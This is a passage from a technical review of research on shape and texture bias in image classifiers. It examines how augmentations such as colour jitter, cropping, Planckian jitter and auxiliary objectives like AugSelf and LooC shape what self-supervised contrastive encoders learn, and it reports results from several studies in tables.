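A ResNet-50 trained with labels and ordinary random crops gave answers that matched the shape in 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture in 48.4 per cent, a shape bias of 19.5 per cent. The other 39.9 per cent of answers matched neither and are excluded from the score. Shape bias can therefore rise because a classifier gives more shape answers or only because it gives fewer texture answers. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8 per cent shape answers and 2 per cent texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

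### Augmentation and objective

Convolutional networks are quite able to learn shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting cues, the networks learned shape labels at least as easily as texture labels. The low scores must therefore come from something about training on ImageNet, so they varied the augmentations. Each row below is a supervised ResNet-50 with random crops and one further augmentation, applied to half of the training images (all figures in per cent):

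| Added augmentation | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Sobel filtering | 12.8 | 38.9 | 24.8 | 71.2 |
| Blur | 14.1 | 41.7 | 25.2 | 75.8 |
| Colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 75.6 |

Colour distortion, using SimCLR's jitter and greyscale conversion, raised shape bias by 6.3 points without reducing accuracy. Noise raised shape bias by 11.2 points, probably because random speckle hides fine surface patterns.

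Random cropping, by contrast, reduced shape bias. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 28.4 per cent with centre crops, which usually keep the whole object in view, and 19.5 per cent with random crops. The other three architectures tested also had a lower shape bias with random crops. The likely reason, also suggested for Trifeature, is that a tight crop keeps an object's texture but often loses its outline.

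The effects of different augmentations add up. Hermann and colleagues combined colour distortion, blur, noise and larger crops, applied them more often and trained for longer. The resulting network had a shape bias of 62.2 per cent, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 71.1 per cent.

They then compared training objectives. For the self-supervised networks they froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on ImageNet labels. The results for ResNet-50, again in per cent, were:

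| Pretraining | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.5 | 48.2 | 38.3 | 21.9 |
| Exemplar | 7.5 | 44.7 | 47.8 | 14.4 |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7 | 37.7 | 44.6 | 31.9 |
| Rotation prediction | 14.2 | 29.8 | 56.0 | 32.3 |
| SimCLR | 17.3 | 29.4 | 53.3 | 37.0 |
| Supervised, SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1 | 34.0 | 42.9 | 40.4 |

SimCLR's augmentations seem to account for all of its advantage in shape bias over the ordinary supervised network. SimCLR scored 15.1 points higher than that network, but a supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentations scored 18.5 points higher. The contrastive objective may even reduce shape bias slightly, since it scored 3.4 points lower than training with labels when both used the same augmentations.

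The individual answers support the same conclusion. SimCLR's share of texture answers was 18.8 percentage points lower than the ordinary supervised network's, but its share of shape answers was only 3.8 points higher, and its answers matched neither cue in over half of the images. Training the supervised network with SimCLR's augmentations raised its share of shape answers by 9.6 points.

Two gaps weaken the inference. Hermann and colleagues did not test SimCLR without its colour distortion and blur, so these augmentations might have a larger or smaller effect under a contrastive objective than under labels. They also took the ordinary supervised network from a different software release, so some of the 18.5 points may come from other differences in training. The comparison between SimCLR and the supervised network with the same augmentations is better controlled, because they trained both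 in the same way.

Colour distortion is also only one part of the training method. The Exemplar method trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one image, much as SimCLR does. Its copies are random crops, each converted to greyscale with probability two-thirds, so colour is an even less dependable cue than in SimCLR. Yet the network had a shape bias of only 14.4 per cent, the lowest in the table. Texture survives both cropping and greyscale conversion, so the network may have relied on it instead of colour. Exemplar also uses a different loss and reached a much lower ImageNet accuracy than SimCLR (41.8 per cent against 69.2), so this comparison does not isolate the effect of removing colour.

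Every network in the table still followed texture more often than shape. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) found much the same in a wider comparison of eight self-supervised networks and 24 supervised ones, reported in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*. Most of the self-supervised networks had a strong texture bias, although such methods commonly train on colour shifts. Three SimCLR networks of different widths were less extreme, with 58.3 to 61.2 per cent texture decisions, but a supervised Inception-V3 was in the same range at 60.7 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues did not determine whether SimCLR's training objective or its augmentations made the difference, but the comparison by Hermann and colleagues suggests it was the augmentations.

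### Removing shortcuts automatically

Human designers chose SimCLR's augmentations. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, had a second network find suitable changes to the images. Like the viewmaker in the feature dropout experiments, this network, called a lens, alters each image to make the encoder's pretraining task harder. The lens minimises

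$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

where the first term is low when the encoder does badly, and the second is the squared difference between the original pixels and the altered ones. A large λ allows only small changes. The lens therefore tends to remove whatever cue makes the task easiest for the smallest change to the pixels.

Minderer and colleagues first added a shortcut to CIFAR-10 images to see whether the lens would remove it. The encoder had to predict how far each image had been rotated, and a small arrow in the corner showed the answer. The lens raised the accuracy of a linear probe for object category from 17.8 to 76.8 per cent, close to the 81.8 per cent for images without an arrow.

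The lens's changes to photographs show which cues the encoder was using. For the Exemplar method, the lens shifted the colours of the entire image, and Minderer and colleagues conclude that an encoder can easily match the copies by their average or dominant colour. This result supports the colour-histogram explanation of SimCLR's ablations with a different method, in which nobody specified that the lens should change colours.

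When applied to SimCLR itself, the lens mainly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail. SimCLR already distorts colour and blurs images, so some colour information must still have helped the encoder match views. With the lens, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet stayed below the original 68.9 per cent at every value of λ. The lens did improve accuracy when SimCLR was trained without colour jitter and blur, but not enough to match the full recipe.

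The change was larger on cue-conflict images. Shape determined 28.86 per cent of SimCLR's decisions without the lens and over 40 per cent with it, although ImageNet accuracy did not improve. Because the lens blurs images as well as fading their colours, the increase can't be attributed to colour alone. Minderer and colleagues describe the representations learned with the lens as more semantic. After fine-tuning on 19 varied tasks, the average score rose by 2.7 points, but the score on natural images fell by 1.1.

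### Why the scores for SimCLR differ

Minderer and colleagues reported about 29 per cent shape decisions for SimCLR, Hermann and colleagues reported 37 per cent, and Geirhos and colleagues reported between 39 and 42 per cent. The SimCLR networks in the first two studies had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (68.9 and 69.2 per cent), so accuracy does not explain the gap between those two results.

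Training details can change the shape-bias score considerably. Hermann and colleagues found that higher learning rates increased shape bias. They also note that Geirhos's group reported a score of 42.9 per cent for AlexNet using one software library and later 25.3 per cent using another. That difference is larger than any between the SimCLR figures.

Studies also summarise the answers differently. Hermann and colleagues pool all images, whereas Geirhos and colleagues plot an average over categories. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) usually reports the median category. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) compares an image's representation with those of a shape match and a texture match, without using a classifier. It records whichever match is closer, so every trial counts towards the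 score.

The set of permitted answers may affect measured shape bias the most. Kim and colleagues tested many convolutional networks on the standard images. When they permitted any ImageNet class, the networks' answers matched the shape 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent, on average. When they permitted only the test's own categories, the averages were 20 and 30 per cent. Shape bias calculated from these averages rises from 16 to 40 per cent, although the networks and images are the same. A difference of a few points between two studies therefore means little. Comparisons within one study, such as Hermann and colleagues' between SimCLR and supervised training, are more reliable.

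### Doubts about the images, and results for newer encoders

Style transfer does not always produce a recognisable texture. Hermann and colleagues report that people told to classify the images by texture were right only 14.2 per cent of the time, against 6.25 per cent for guessing. Kim and colleagues found that their 88 participants agreed with each other much less about the textures than about the shapes.

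An alternative test, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture cues in separate images. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of them recognisable mainly by shape (such as an hourglass) and half by texture (such as brain coral). Each image's score is one divided by the rank of the correct class when all the classes are ranked by the network's output. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

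A ResNet-50 trained with labels and random crops had a texture preference of 0.77 on the standard images and 0.49 on the new ones. Three contrastive ResNet-50s showed significantly more shape preference than this baseline on the new test (*p* = 0.009) but not on the standard one (*p* = 0.684). The baseline lacked the contrastive networks' augmentations, so the difference could come from the augmentations, the contrastive objective or both. The new test also contains no images whose cues disagree, so it measures sensitivity to each cue separately, which is not quite the same as feature preference. For example, a network could recognise both hourglasses and coral perfectly and still follow texture when shown a coral-covered hourglass.

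The two tests agree better for newer self-supervised encoders. Kim and colleagues fitted linear probes to three DINOv2 encoders and found a significant shape preference on both sets of images. DINOv2 therefore lacks the strong texture bias of the self-supervised networks of 2020. But it differs from those networks in many ways besides augmentation, so this result is not evidence about colour jitter in particular.

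### What shape bias can show about colour

When style transfer copies an elephant's skin onto another image, it copies the grey colour as well as the wrinkles. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the "texture" in these images includes colour and pieces of local shape, and also fills the background. A classifier that has stopped using colour has one less cue for "elephant", so its shape bias could rise even if it relies on texture in the narrow sense, here the wrinkles, as much as before.

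One could check this by converting the knife and the other images to greyscale and repeating the comparison. If the 6.3-point gain from colour distortion came from the network ignoring the elephant's grey, the gain should shrink or disappear. If the gain remained, colour distortion would have changed how much the network relies on shape relative to surface pattern. Neither Hermann and colleagues nor Minderer and colleagues report such a comparison.

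Shape bias is therefore only a loose guide to a network's use of colour. The Gaussian noise result suggests that shape bias can rise without any change in how a network treats colour, and Exemplar's score suggests that it can stay low in a network trained to ignore colour.

The score also does not measure reliance on cues outside the object, such as the road surface behind the fire engine. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) includes a test in which a tiled copy of the background replaces the object. With nine categories to choose from, guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time. A supervised network was right 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 14.8 for MoCo-v2, 12.7 for BYOL and 15.8 for SwAV, another self-supervised method. On this test, at least, the self-supervised networks did not rely more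 on backgrounds than the supervised one.

### Tests that involve colour directly

Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work that found a preference for shape over colour in networks trained on ImageNet. The preference for colour that networks show on artificial images evidently does not always persist after training on labelled photographs, where many categories come in several colours. Testing contrastive encoders on images whose shape and colour cues disagree would show whether colour jitter also reduces the preference for colour when training without labels.

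*The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (Zhuang, 2023) comes closest and appears to find the reverse. Zhuang trained three contrastive ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using MoCo, SimCLR and SimSiam, and one network with labels. All three contrastive networks gave the same wrong answer on 265 test images that the supervised network classified correctly, including a brown aeroplane that they classified as a horse.

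For each of these 265 images, Zhuang found the four nearest neighbours in each network's representation and measured how much their hue distributions differed from the original image's. The average distance ranged from 27.0 to 28.9 for the contrastive networks and was 33.2 for the supervised one. Zhuang concludes that contrastive representations depend more on colour.

The choice of images makes this conclusion doubtful. The supervised network classified all 265 correctly, so its neighbours for the brown aeroplane were other aeroplanes in various colours. The contrastive networks placed the same picture among horses. Neighbours from the wrong category must resemble a picture in some other way, often in colour. A fairer comparison would use all the test images, or add a matching set that only the supervised network misclassified.

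On the full test set, the contrastive networks depended slightly less on colour than the supervised network did. Jittering the colours of the test images lowered the contrastive networks' accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points and the supervised network's by 2.2. Converting the images to greyscale lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.4 points for the contrastive networks and 5.4 for the supervised one. Zhuang attributes this robustness to the augmentations used in pretraining.

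Zhuang also tested the networks on 261 silhouettes and concluded that contrastive representations contain less shape information. The supervised network identified 60.9 per cent of the silhouettes, MoCo 55.2, SimCLR 46.7 and SimSiam 56.7. But the supervised network was also more accurate on ordinary images, at 95.2 per cent against about 88 for the contrastive networks. Dividing each network's silhouette score by its ordinary accuracy leaves only SimCLR clearly behind, at 53 per cent, compared with 64 for the supervised network, 63 for MoCo and 64 for SimSiam.

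Burgert and colleagues removed colour from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. A ResNet-50 trained with basic augmentations kept 92.4 per cent, and one trained with a modern recipe kept 94.8. CLIP kept 98.4, and people kept 99.9. These networks therefore do not need colour to recognise most everyday objects. Cutting the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces left the basic ResNet-50 with only 27.6 per cent of its accuracy.

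Tests on greyscale images measure whether a classifier can manage without colour, but not whether it follows colour when cues conflict. A classifier might recognise a grey fire engine by its ladder but still call a blue one a car, because blue is evidence for the wrong answer while grey favours neither. To measure how much a classifier follows colour over other cues, researchers would have to recolour objects with the typical colours of other categories, keep their shapes and textures fixed, and compare encoders that differ only in colour jitter. There seems to be no established test of this kind for DINOv2 or its successors.

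## What each augmentation makes a network ignore, and the cost on tasks that need it

Colour jitter, cropping, flipping and blurring all make the two views of an image differ in contrastive pretraining, and an encoder should become less sensitive to whatever each of them changes. This can help one task and harm another. A vehicle classifier can do without paint colour, but a program that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones needs colour. A program that locates the ladder on a fire engine needs positions, which cropping makes unreliable.

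### Spatial and appearance augmentations

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, pretrained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet with MoCo-v2. The networks differed only in their augmentations:

- Default: random crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur.
- Spatial: random crops and flips only.
- Appearance: colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur, applied to a fixed central crop.

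The jitter had half of SimCLR's default strength, so it shifted hues by at most 36° either way.

To measure invariance, they altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in many ways and compared the encoder's output before and after each change. One of their measures is a cosine similarity,

$$S_t = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \cos\big(G(f(x)-\bar f),\ G(f(t(x))-\bar f)\big)$$

where *t* is the change, $\bar f$ is the encoder's average output, and *G* rescales the output so that it varies equally in every direction. A score of 1 means complete invariance. Because of the rescaling, a faint colour feature counts as much as a strong one. An encoder that outputs the shape bit and the colour bit of the two-bit example would score 0 when colour flips, however much jitter had shrunk its colour output. The score therefore depends mainly on how many directions of the output respond to a change, and much less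 on how strong the response is.

| Change to the image | Untrained | Supervised | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Greyscale | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Brightness | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Blur | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

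The Spatial network was less invariant to hue than an untrained network, which fits the colour-histogram explanation of the SimCLR ablations. The effects also extended beyond the changes used in training. The test hues covered the whole colour circle, far more than the 36° used in training, and the Spatial network became the most invariant to rotation although none of the networks had trained on rotated images.

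Ericsson and Gouk then tested the networks on sets of photographs of the same object or scene under different conditions. When the viewpoint changed, the Spatial network was the most invariant (0.88), followed by Default (0.77) and Appearance (0.64). When the colour of the light on a textured surface changed, the order reversed, and Appearance scored 0.99, Default 0.97 and Spatial 0.78. Artificial jitter therefore produces some invariance to real changes in the colour of light, but it worked less well for changes in the direction of light. When a spotlight moved around an object in a dark room, the Spatial network was the most invariant (0.90) and Appearance the least (0.79), probably because a moving spotlight hides different parts of the object, much as cropping does.

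Four other self-supervised methods, including BYOL, fell between the Spatial and Appearance networks on both kinds of invariance. The methods compared all use broadly similar augmentations, so the result supports only the claim that none of these methods produced an encoder highly invariant in both ways. It does not establish Ericsson and Gouk's stronger conclusion that no encoder can be.

A cue could sometimes be decoded even from a network that was highly invariant to it. On von Kügelgen and colleagues' rendered scenes, a nonlinear predictor recovered the object's colour with an R² of 0.93 from the Spatial network and 0.56 from Appearance, and the spotlight's colour with 0.91 and 0.22. But it could still recover the background colour from Appearance, with an R² of 0.88. Von Kügelgen and colleagues had found almost no background hue in their own encoders after colour distortion, but those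 encoders had eight outputs, compared with 2,048 for a ResNet-50, and had been trained on the scenes themselves.

### Which network suits which task

Ericsson and Gouk froze each encoder and fitted linear models for six tasks. Three involve recognising objects: CIFAR-10, Caltech101 and Flowers, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. The other three involve predicting locations, which are points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes, in 300W and CelebA, and people's joints in Leeds Sports Pose. The recognition scores are accuracies and the others are R² values.

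| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | Caltech101 | Flowers | 300W | CelebA | Sports Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Default | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Spatial | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Spatial and Appearance joined | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
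| All three joined | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Three Default encoders joined | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

Default adds crops and flips to the Appearance augmentations. This raised accuracy on Flowers from 0.20, no better than an untrained network, to 0.83, but lowered R² on 300W from 0.68 to 0.47. Cropping puts the corner of an eye in a different place in each view, so pretraining trains the encoder to ignore its position. Ericsson and Gouk conclude that pose-related tasks benefit from appearance augmentations. The advantage is clear on 300W but small on CelebA, and the Default network did best on Sports Pose.

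Default adds colour jitter, greyscale and blur to the crops used in Spatial. These additions improved every score, and the flowers score rose by nine points. Flower classification is a standard example of a task that colour jitter harms, and the colour experiments below suggest why it improved here.

Joining the outputs of all three networks side by side in one longer vector gave an average of 0.71 over the six tasks, compared with 0.67 for Default alone. Three separately trained Default encoders joined the same way averaged 0.69, so about half of the gain comes from having more features. The rest comes mainly from 300W, where mixing the augmentations gave 0.65 instead of 0.52. Recognition was slightly worse with the mixture. Pretraining three networks of either kind takes three times as much compute as pretraining one.

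### What cropping teaches

A tight crop of a fire engine may show only the cab or only the ladder. Matching two such crops should teach the network to recognise a partly hidden object, an ability called occlusion invariance. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this on a supervised ResNet-50 and two contrastive ones, trained with MoCo-v2 and with PIRL, which crops even more aggressively.

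They looked for individual units of the network that respond reliably to an object or category. A unit fires if its activation passes a threshold, set so that it fires on about as many images as one class contains. For each class, they took the ten units that kept firing most consistently as the images changed. The score is their average firing rate as a percentage of the highest possible value:

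| What changes | Supervised | MoCo-v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the object is hidden | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of the light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Which object of the category | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The contrastive networks did better only on occlusion. Cropping a photograph of a fire engine doesn't show it from another side, so cropping provides no direct training on viewpoint. The contrastive loss also treats two different fire engines as negatives, which would explain the low scores for different objects of one category.

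Ericsson and Gouk appear to contradict the viewpoint result. Using cosine similarity on the same collection of objects photographed from different angles, they scored MoCo-v2's Default network higher than the supervised one, 0.77 to 0.64. The results probably differ because the measures do. A supervised network can have ten units that respond to a mug from every side while the rest of its output changes a great deal, and only cosine similarity takes the rest into account. A few dependable units may be enough for a linear classifier, but cosine similarity is more relevant to methods that compare whole representations, such as a search for similar images.

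Cropping also depends on photographs that show one object in the middle, as most in ImageNet do. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a chair and the other a table, and training makes the network represent them alike. Purushwalkam and Gupta pretrained MoCo-v2 on 118,000 everyday scenes and, separately, on the same number of single objects cut out of such scenes. On pictures of single objects, the network trained on whole scenes had an average precision of 71.9 per cent, and the one trained on single objects had 75.3 per cent. On complete photographs, the network trained on scenes did better, with 64.4 per cent against 59.6, perhaps because it could use some objects to identify others that often occur with them.

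Video can supply the changes that cropping lacks, since objects turn, deform and pass behind one another. Purushwalkam and Gupta formed positive pairs from frames at least 40 apart, and also from regions tracked between such frames. Ordinary MoCo-v2 trained on the same videos had a viewpoint score of 81.6 and a linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet of 30.3 per cent. Using tracked regions raised these to 85.0 and 36.5 per cent. Pairing whole frames without tracking raised the viewpoint score to 83.9 but slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy, to 29.3 per cent.

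### Colour information and the strength of jitter

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, measured how much colour information an encoder keeps as jitter gets stronger. They pretrained ResNet-18s on STL10, a collection of small photographs, using SimSiam, which matches views without negatives. They then estimated the mutual information between each image's representation *z* and its colour histogram *C*, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The estimate comes from a matching game like SimCLR's, in which a network has to pick the histogram that belongs to a representation from *N* candidates. If its average loss is $\mathcal{L}_N$, then

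$$I(C; z) \geq \log N - \mathcal{L}_N$$

Estimated colour information fell as jitter became stronger, and so did linear-probe accuracy on Flowers and on Food, a dataset of photographed dishes. At the standard strength, which Ericsson and Gouk used, accuracy was 59.2 per cent on Flowers and 34.0 per cent on Food.

Another test shows that a linear classifier could read little colour information from the standard encoder's features. Lee and colleagues rearranged the red, green and blue channels of images and used the classifier to identify which of the six possible orders each image had. It was right 24.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing.

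Accuracy falls as jitter gets stronger, but this doesn't prove that lost colour is the cause, because stronger jitter also distorts brightness and contrast more. Lee and colleagues have better evidence. They kept the jitter but added a separate training objective that encouraged the encoder to retain colour, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points on Flowers and 6.3 points on Food.

### Planckian jitter

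Ordinary jitter can turn a red fire engine magenta, which no street lamp or evening sky would do. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini and colleagues replace it with changes that imitate different sources of light. An ideal glowing body emits light whose spectrum depends only on its temperature *T*. Planck's law gives the power at each wavelength λ:

$$\sigma_T(\lambda) = \frac{2\pi h c^2}{\lambda^5\left(e^{hc/(kT\lambda)}-1\right)}$$

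Here *h* is Planck's constant, *c* the speed of light and *k* Boltzmann's constant. The method draws *T* at random between 3,000 kelvin (orange light) and 15,000 kelvin (bluish light), a range that covers many natural and artificial lights. It converts the spectrum into red, green and blue values and multiplies the image's colour channels by them. It then varies brightness and contrast but never converts the image to greyscale.

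This lighting change turns a white van slightly orange or blue, but it can only make a pure red pixel brighter or darker, because the pixel's green and blue values are zero and stay zero when multiplied. Paint colour therefore remains a fairly reliable cue for matching views. This preserves colour information, but it also lets the network partly return to the shortcut of matching colour histograms.

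Zini and colleagues pretrained encoders with SimSiam at two image sizes and fitted linear probes for datasets in which colour matters. The 64-pixel encoders trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, and the 224-pixel ones on ImageNet itself. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Colour augmentation | Birds | Fruit and vegetables | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels: none | 18.8 | 24.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
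| 64 pixels: ordinary jitter | 19.4 | 23.9 | 26.0 | 46.3 |
| 64 pixels: Planckian | 25.1 | 28.9 | 32.5 | 52.4 |
| 64 pixels: both encoders joined | 30.5 | 39.7 | 38.2 | 61.6 |
| 224 pixels: ordinary jitter | 54.5 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 93.2 |
| 224 pixels: Planckian | 56.3 | 65.8 | 77.4 | 90.3 |
| 224 pixels: both encoders joined | 60.7 | 74.7 | 80.5 | 94.0 |
| 224 pixels: two ordinary encoders joined | 56.2 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 93.1 |

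At 64 pixels, Planckian jitter beat ordinary jitter on all four datasets. At 224 pixels, it did better on birds and textures but worse on produce and flowers. Zini and colleagues suggest that a sharp photograph of a flower contains enough shape and texture to identify it, so colour adds little. To test this, they shrank the test images to 64 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy on Flowers fell from 91.9 to 49.2 per cent with ordinary jitter, but only from 89.2 to 70.1 per cent with Planckian jitter.

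This probably explains why jitter and blur helped with flowers in Ericsson and Gouk's experiment, which used sharp photographs. Resolution is not the whole explanation, because ordinary jitter was better for flowers than no colour augmentation even at 64 pixels. At 32 pixels, with encoders pretrained on CIFAR-100, it was worse, with 30.0 per cent accuracy against 36.5. The harm was more consistent for the textures, where ordinary jitter lowered accuracy by almost ten points compared with none.

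Planckian jitter lowers accuracy on tasks where colour matters less. On CIFAR-100 with 32-pixel images, accuracy was 59.9 per cent with ordinary jitter and 47.3 per cent with Planckian jitter. Zini and colleagues attribute this to weaker shape and texture features, since the network can match more views by colour, though they did not measure shape separately. The gap was smaller with some other methods. VICReg, which uses no negative pairs, scored 65.2 per cent with ordinary jitter and 59.2 per cent with Planckian jitter.

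Greyscale conversion may matter more than its place at the end of the recipe suggests. On CIFAR-100, leaving it out while keeping ordinary jitter lowered accuracy from 59.9 to 42.0 per cent, the same as with no colour augmentation. On the 64-pixel version of ImageNet, leaving it out lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The CIFAR-100 result is plausible because a network cannot use hue to match a grey view, even if the size of the drop depends on the dataset.

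To measure how far classifiers relied on colour, Zini and colleagues trained flower classifiers on colour images and tested them on greyscale ones. Accuracy fell from 92.7 to 89.5 per cent with the ordinary encoder, and from 89.0 to 21.4 per cent with the Planckian one. The classifier using the Planckian encoder evidently relied heavily on colour, even though the photographs contained enough shape and texture for the other classifier to work almost as well without it. Some of the larger drop may have occurred because the Planckian encoder's pretraining included no greyscale images.

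Joining the two encoders gave the best result on every dataset in the table. Joining two ordinary encoders helped much less, so the improvement here comes mostly from the different augmentations rather than the extra features.

### Predicting how the views differ

Joining encoders requires pretraining several of them. Lee and colleagues get a single encoder to keep the information by adding a second objective, called AugSelf, to the usual one:

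$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert \phi\big(f(v_1), f(v_2)\big) - (\omega_1 - \omega_2)\big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for matching the views $v_1$ and $v_2$. The second trains a small network φ to predict the difference between the settings ω used to make the two views. For colour, these settings are the amounts of change in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. If one view of the fire engine is red and the other magenta, φ can estimate the hue shift only if the encoder *f* records both colours. In a similar term for cropping, the prediction target is the difference in position and size.

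The two terms can coexist because the matching loss acts on the output of the projection head, while φ takes the encoder's output directly as input. The head can therefore discard colour that the encoder keeps. Lee and colleagues found that the average similarity between the head's outputs for an original image and an altered copy was almost the same without AugSelf (0.926) as with it (0.925). But with AugSelf, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder at identifying the order of the colour channels rose to 60.5 per cent.

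The next table gives linear-probe accuracy, in per cent, for the encoders trained on STL10:

| AugSelf predicts | STL10 | CIFAR-100 | Food | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2 | 54.9 | 34.0 | 59.2 |
| Crop | 86.0 | 55.8 | 35.7 | 62.1 |
| Colour | 85.6 | 58.1 | 40.3 | 71.1 |
| Crop and colour | 85.7 | 58.7 | 41.6 | 72.2 |

Predicting colour helped most on Food and Flowers, as expected if lost colour was the problem, and it did not reduce accuracy on STL10 itself. The gains were smaller with larger encoders pretrained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On Flowers, accuracy rose from 88.1 to 90.7 per cent for SimSiam and from 82.4 to 85.7 per cent for MoCo-v2. Accuracy fell slightly in two of 22 comparisons, for SimSiam on car models and for MoCo-v2 on aircraft.

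Some of the benefit survived fine-tuning, with accuracy on Food rising from 66.7 to 70.2 per cent. Lee and colleagues penalised weights for moving away from their pretrained values, so the networks had less freedom than usual to relearn colour from the pixels.

Predicting the colour difference is not enough on its own. An encoder that Lee and colleagues trained only on this task scored 54.4 per cent on Flowers, close to SimSiam, but only 61.1 per cent on STL10.

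### Separate spaces for each kind of variation

*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses several projection heads on one encoder. One head learns to ignore every augmentation, as in ordinary contrastive training, and each of the others learns to ignore all but one. The method, called LooC (leave-one-out contrastive learning), needs extra views of each image. For the head that stays sensitive to colour, the extra view has the same jitter settings as the starting view but different settings for the other augmentations.

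Let *q* be the colour head's output for the starting view, *k*⁺ its output for the view with matching colours, *k*′ its outputs for the other views of the same image, and *k*⁻ its outputs for other images. The loss for this head is

$$\ell_{\text{colour}} = -\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k^+/\tau}}{e^{q\cdot k^+/\tau}+\sum_{k'}e^{q\cdot k'/\tau}+\sum_{k^-}e^{q\cdot k^-/\tau}}$$

A magenta copy of a red fire engine is a negative in this head, although it is a positive in the head that ignores every augmentation. Both heads use the same encoder, so the encoder must keep colour information.

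Without such a head, adding rotation to the augmentations made an encoder's features less useful for detecting rotation. Xiao and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict how many quarter turns an image had been rotated. It was right 61.1 per cent of the time on an ordinary MoCo encoder, 43.3 per cent on a MoCo encoder trained with rotation, and 65.2 per cent with LooC. Accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet was 81.0 per cent for ordinary MoCo, 79.4 per cent for MoCo with rotation and 80.2 per cent for LooC.

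They also tried rotating both views of an image by the same angle, much as Moutakanni and colleagues applied the same jitter to both views. If the correlation account is right, the encoder should then keep the orientation, because it no longer differs between views. Yet the rotation classifier reached only 45.5 per cent. One possible reason is that four orientations supply at most two bits, which hardly help to distinguish an image's other view from 16,384 stored negatives, while a colour histogram can supply far more.

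Giving colour its own head raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 36.7 to 40.1 per cent but hardly affected Flowers, which went from 77.3 to 77.6 per cent with ten labelled images per class. A version that adds rotation and texture heads and joins the outputs of all the heads gained more. Its texture augmentation uses style transfer. On iNaturalist 2019, a dataset of 1,010 species, this version reached 45.9 per cent, compared with 36.2 for ordinary MoCo. MoCo with the same augmentations and several ordinary heads reached 43.4 per cent, so treating each variation separately accounts for only 2.5 of the 9.7 points.

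The full version also gives some evidence about which cues a classifier uses when it has a choice. Xiao and colleagues multiplied each feature by its classifier weight and summed the results for each head. For most ImageNet images, even pickup trucks, the classifier relied mainly on the head that keeps texture. On iNaturalist the contributions were more even, and the colour head mattered most for one species of dragonfly. Adding the texture head to the fully invariant one lowered accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged ImageNet photographs from 48.0 to 44.1 per cent, apparently because the classifier went back to using texture, which such damage makes unreliable.

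AugSelf takes less compute than LooC because it uses the usual two views instead of three or four. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, AugSelf raised MoCo's accuracy on the bird species by 4.8 points, and LooC raised it by 3.4. The two baselines differed by 4.5 points, so the comparison does not establish which method is better.

### Equivariance, and telling the network what changed

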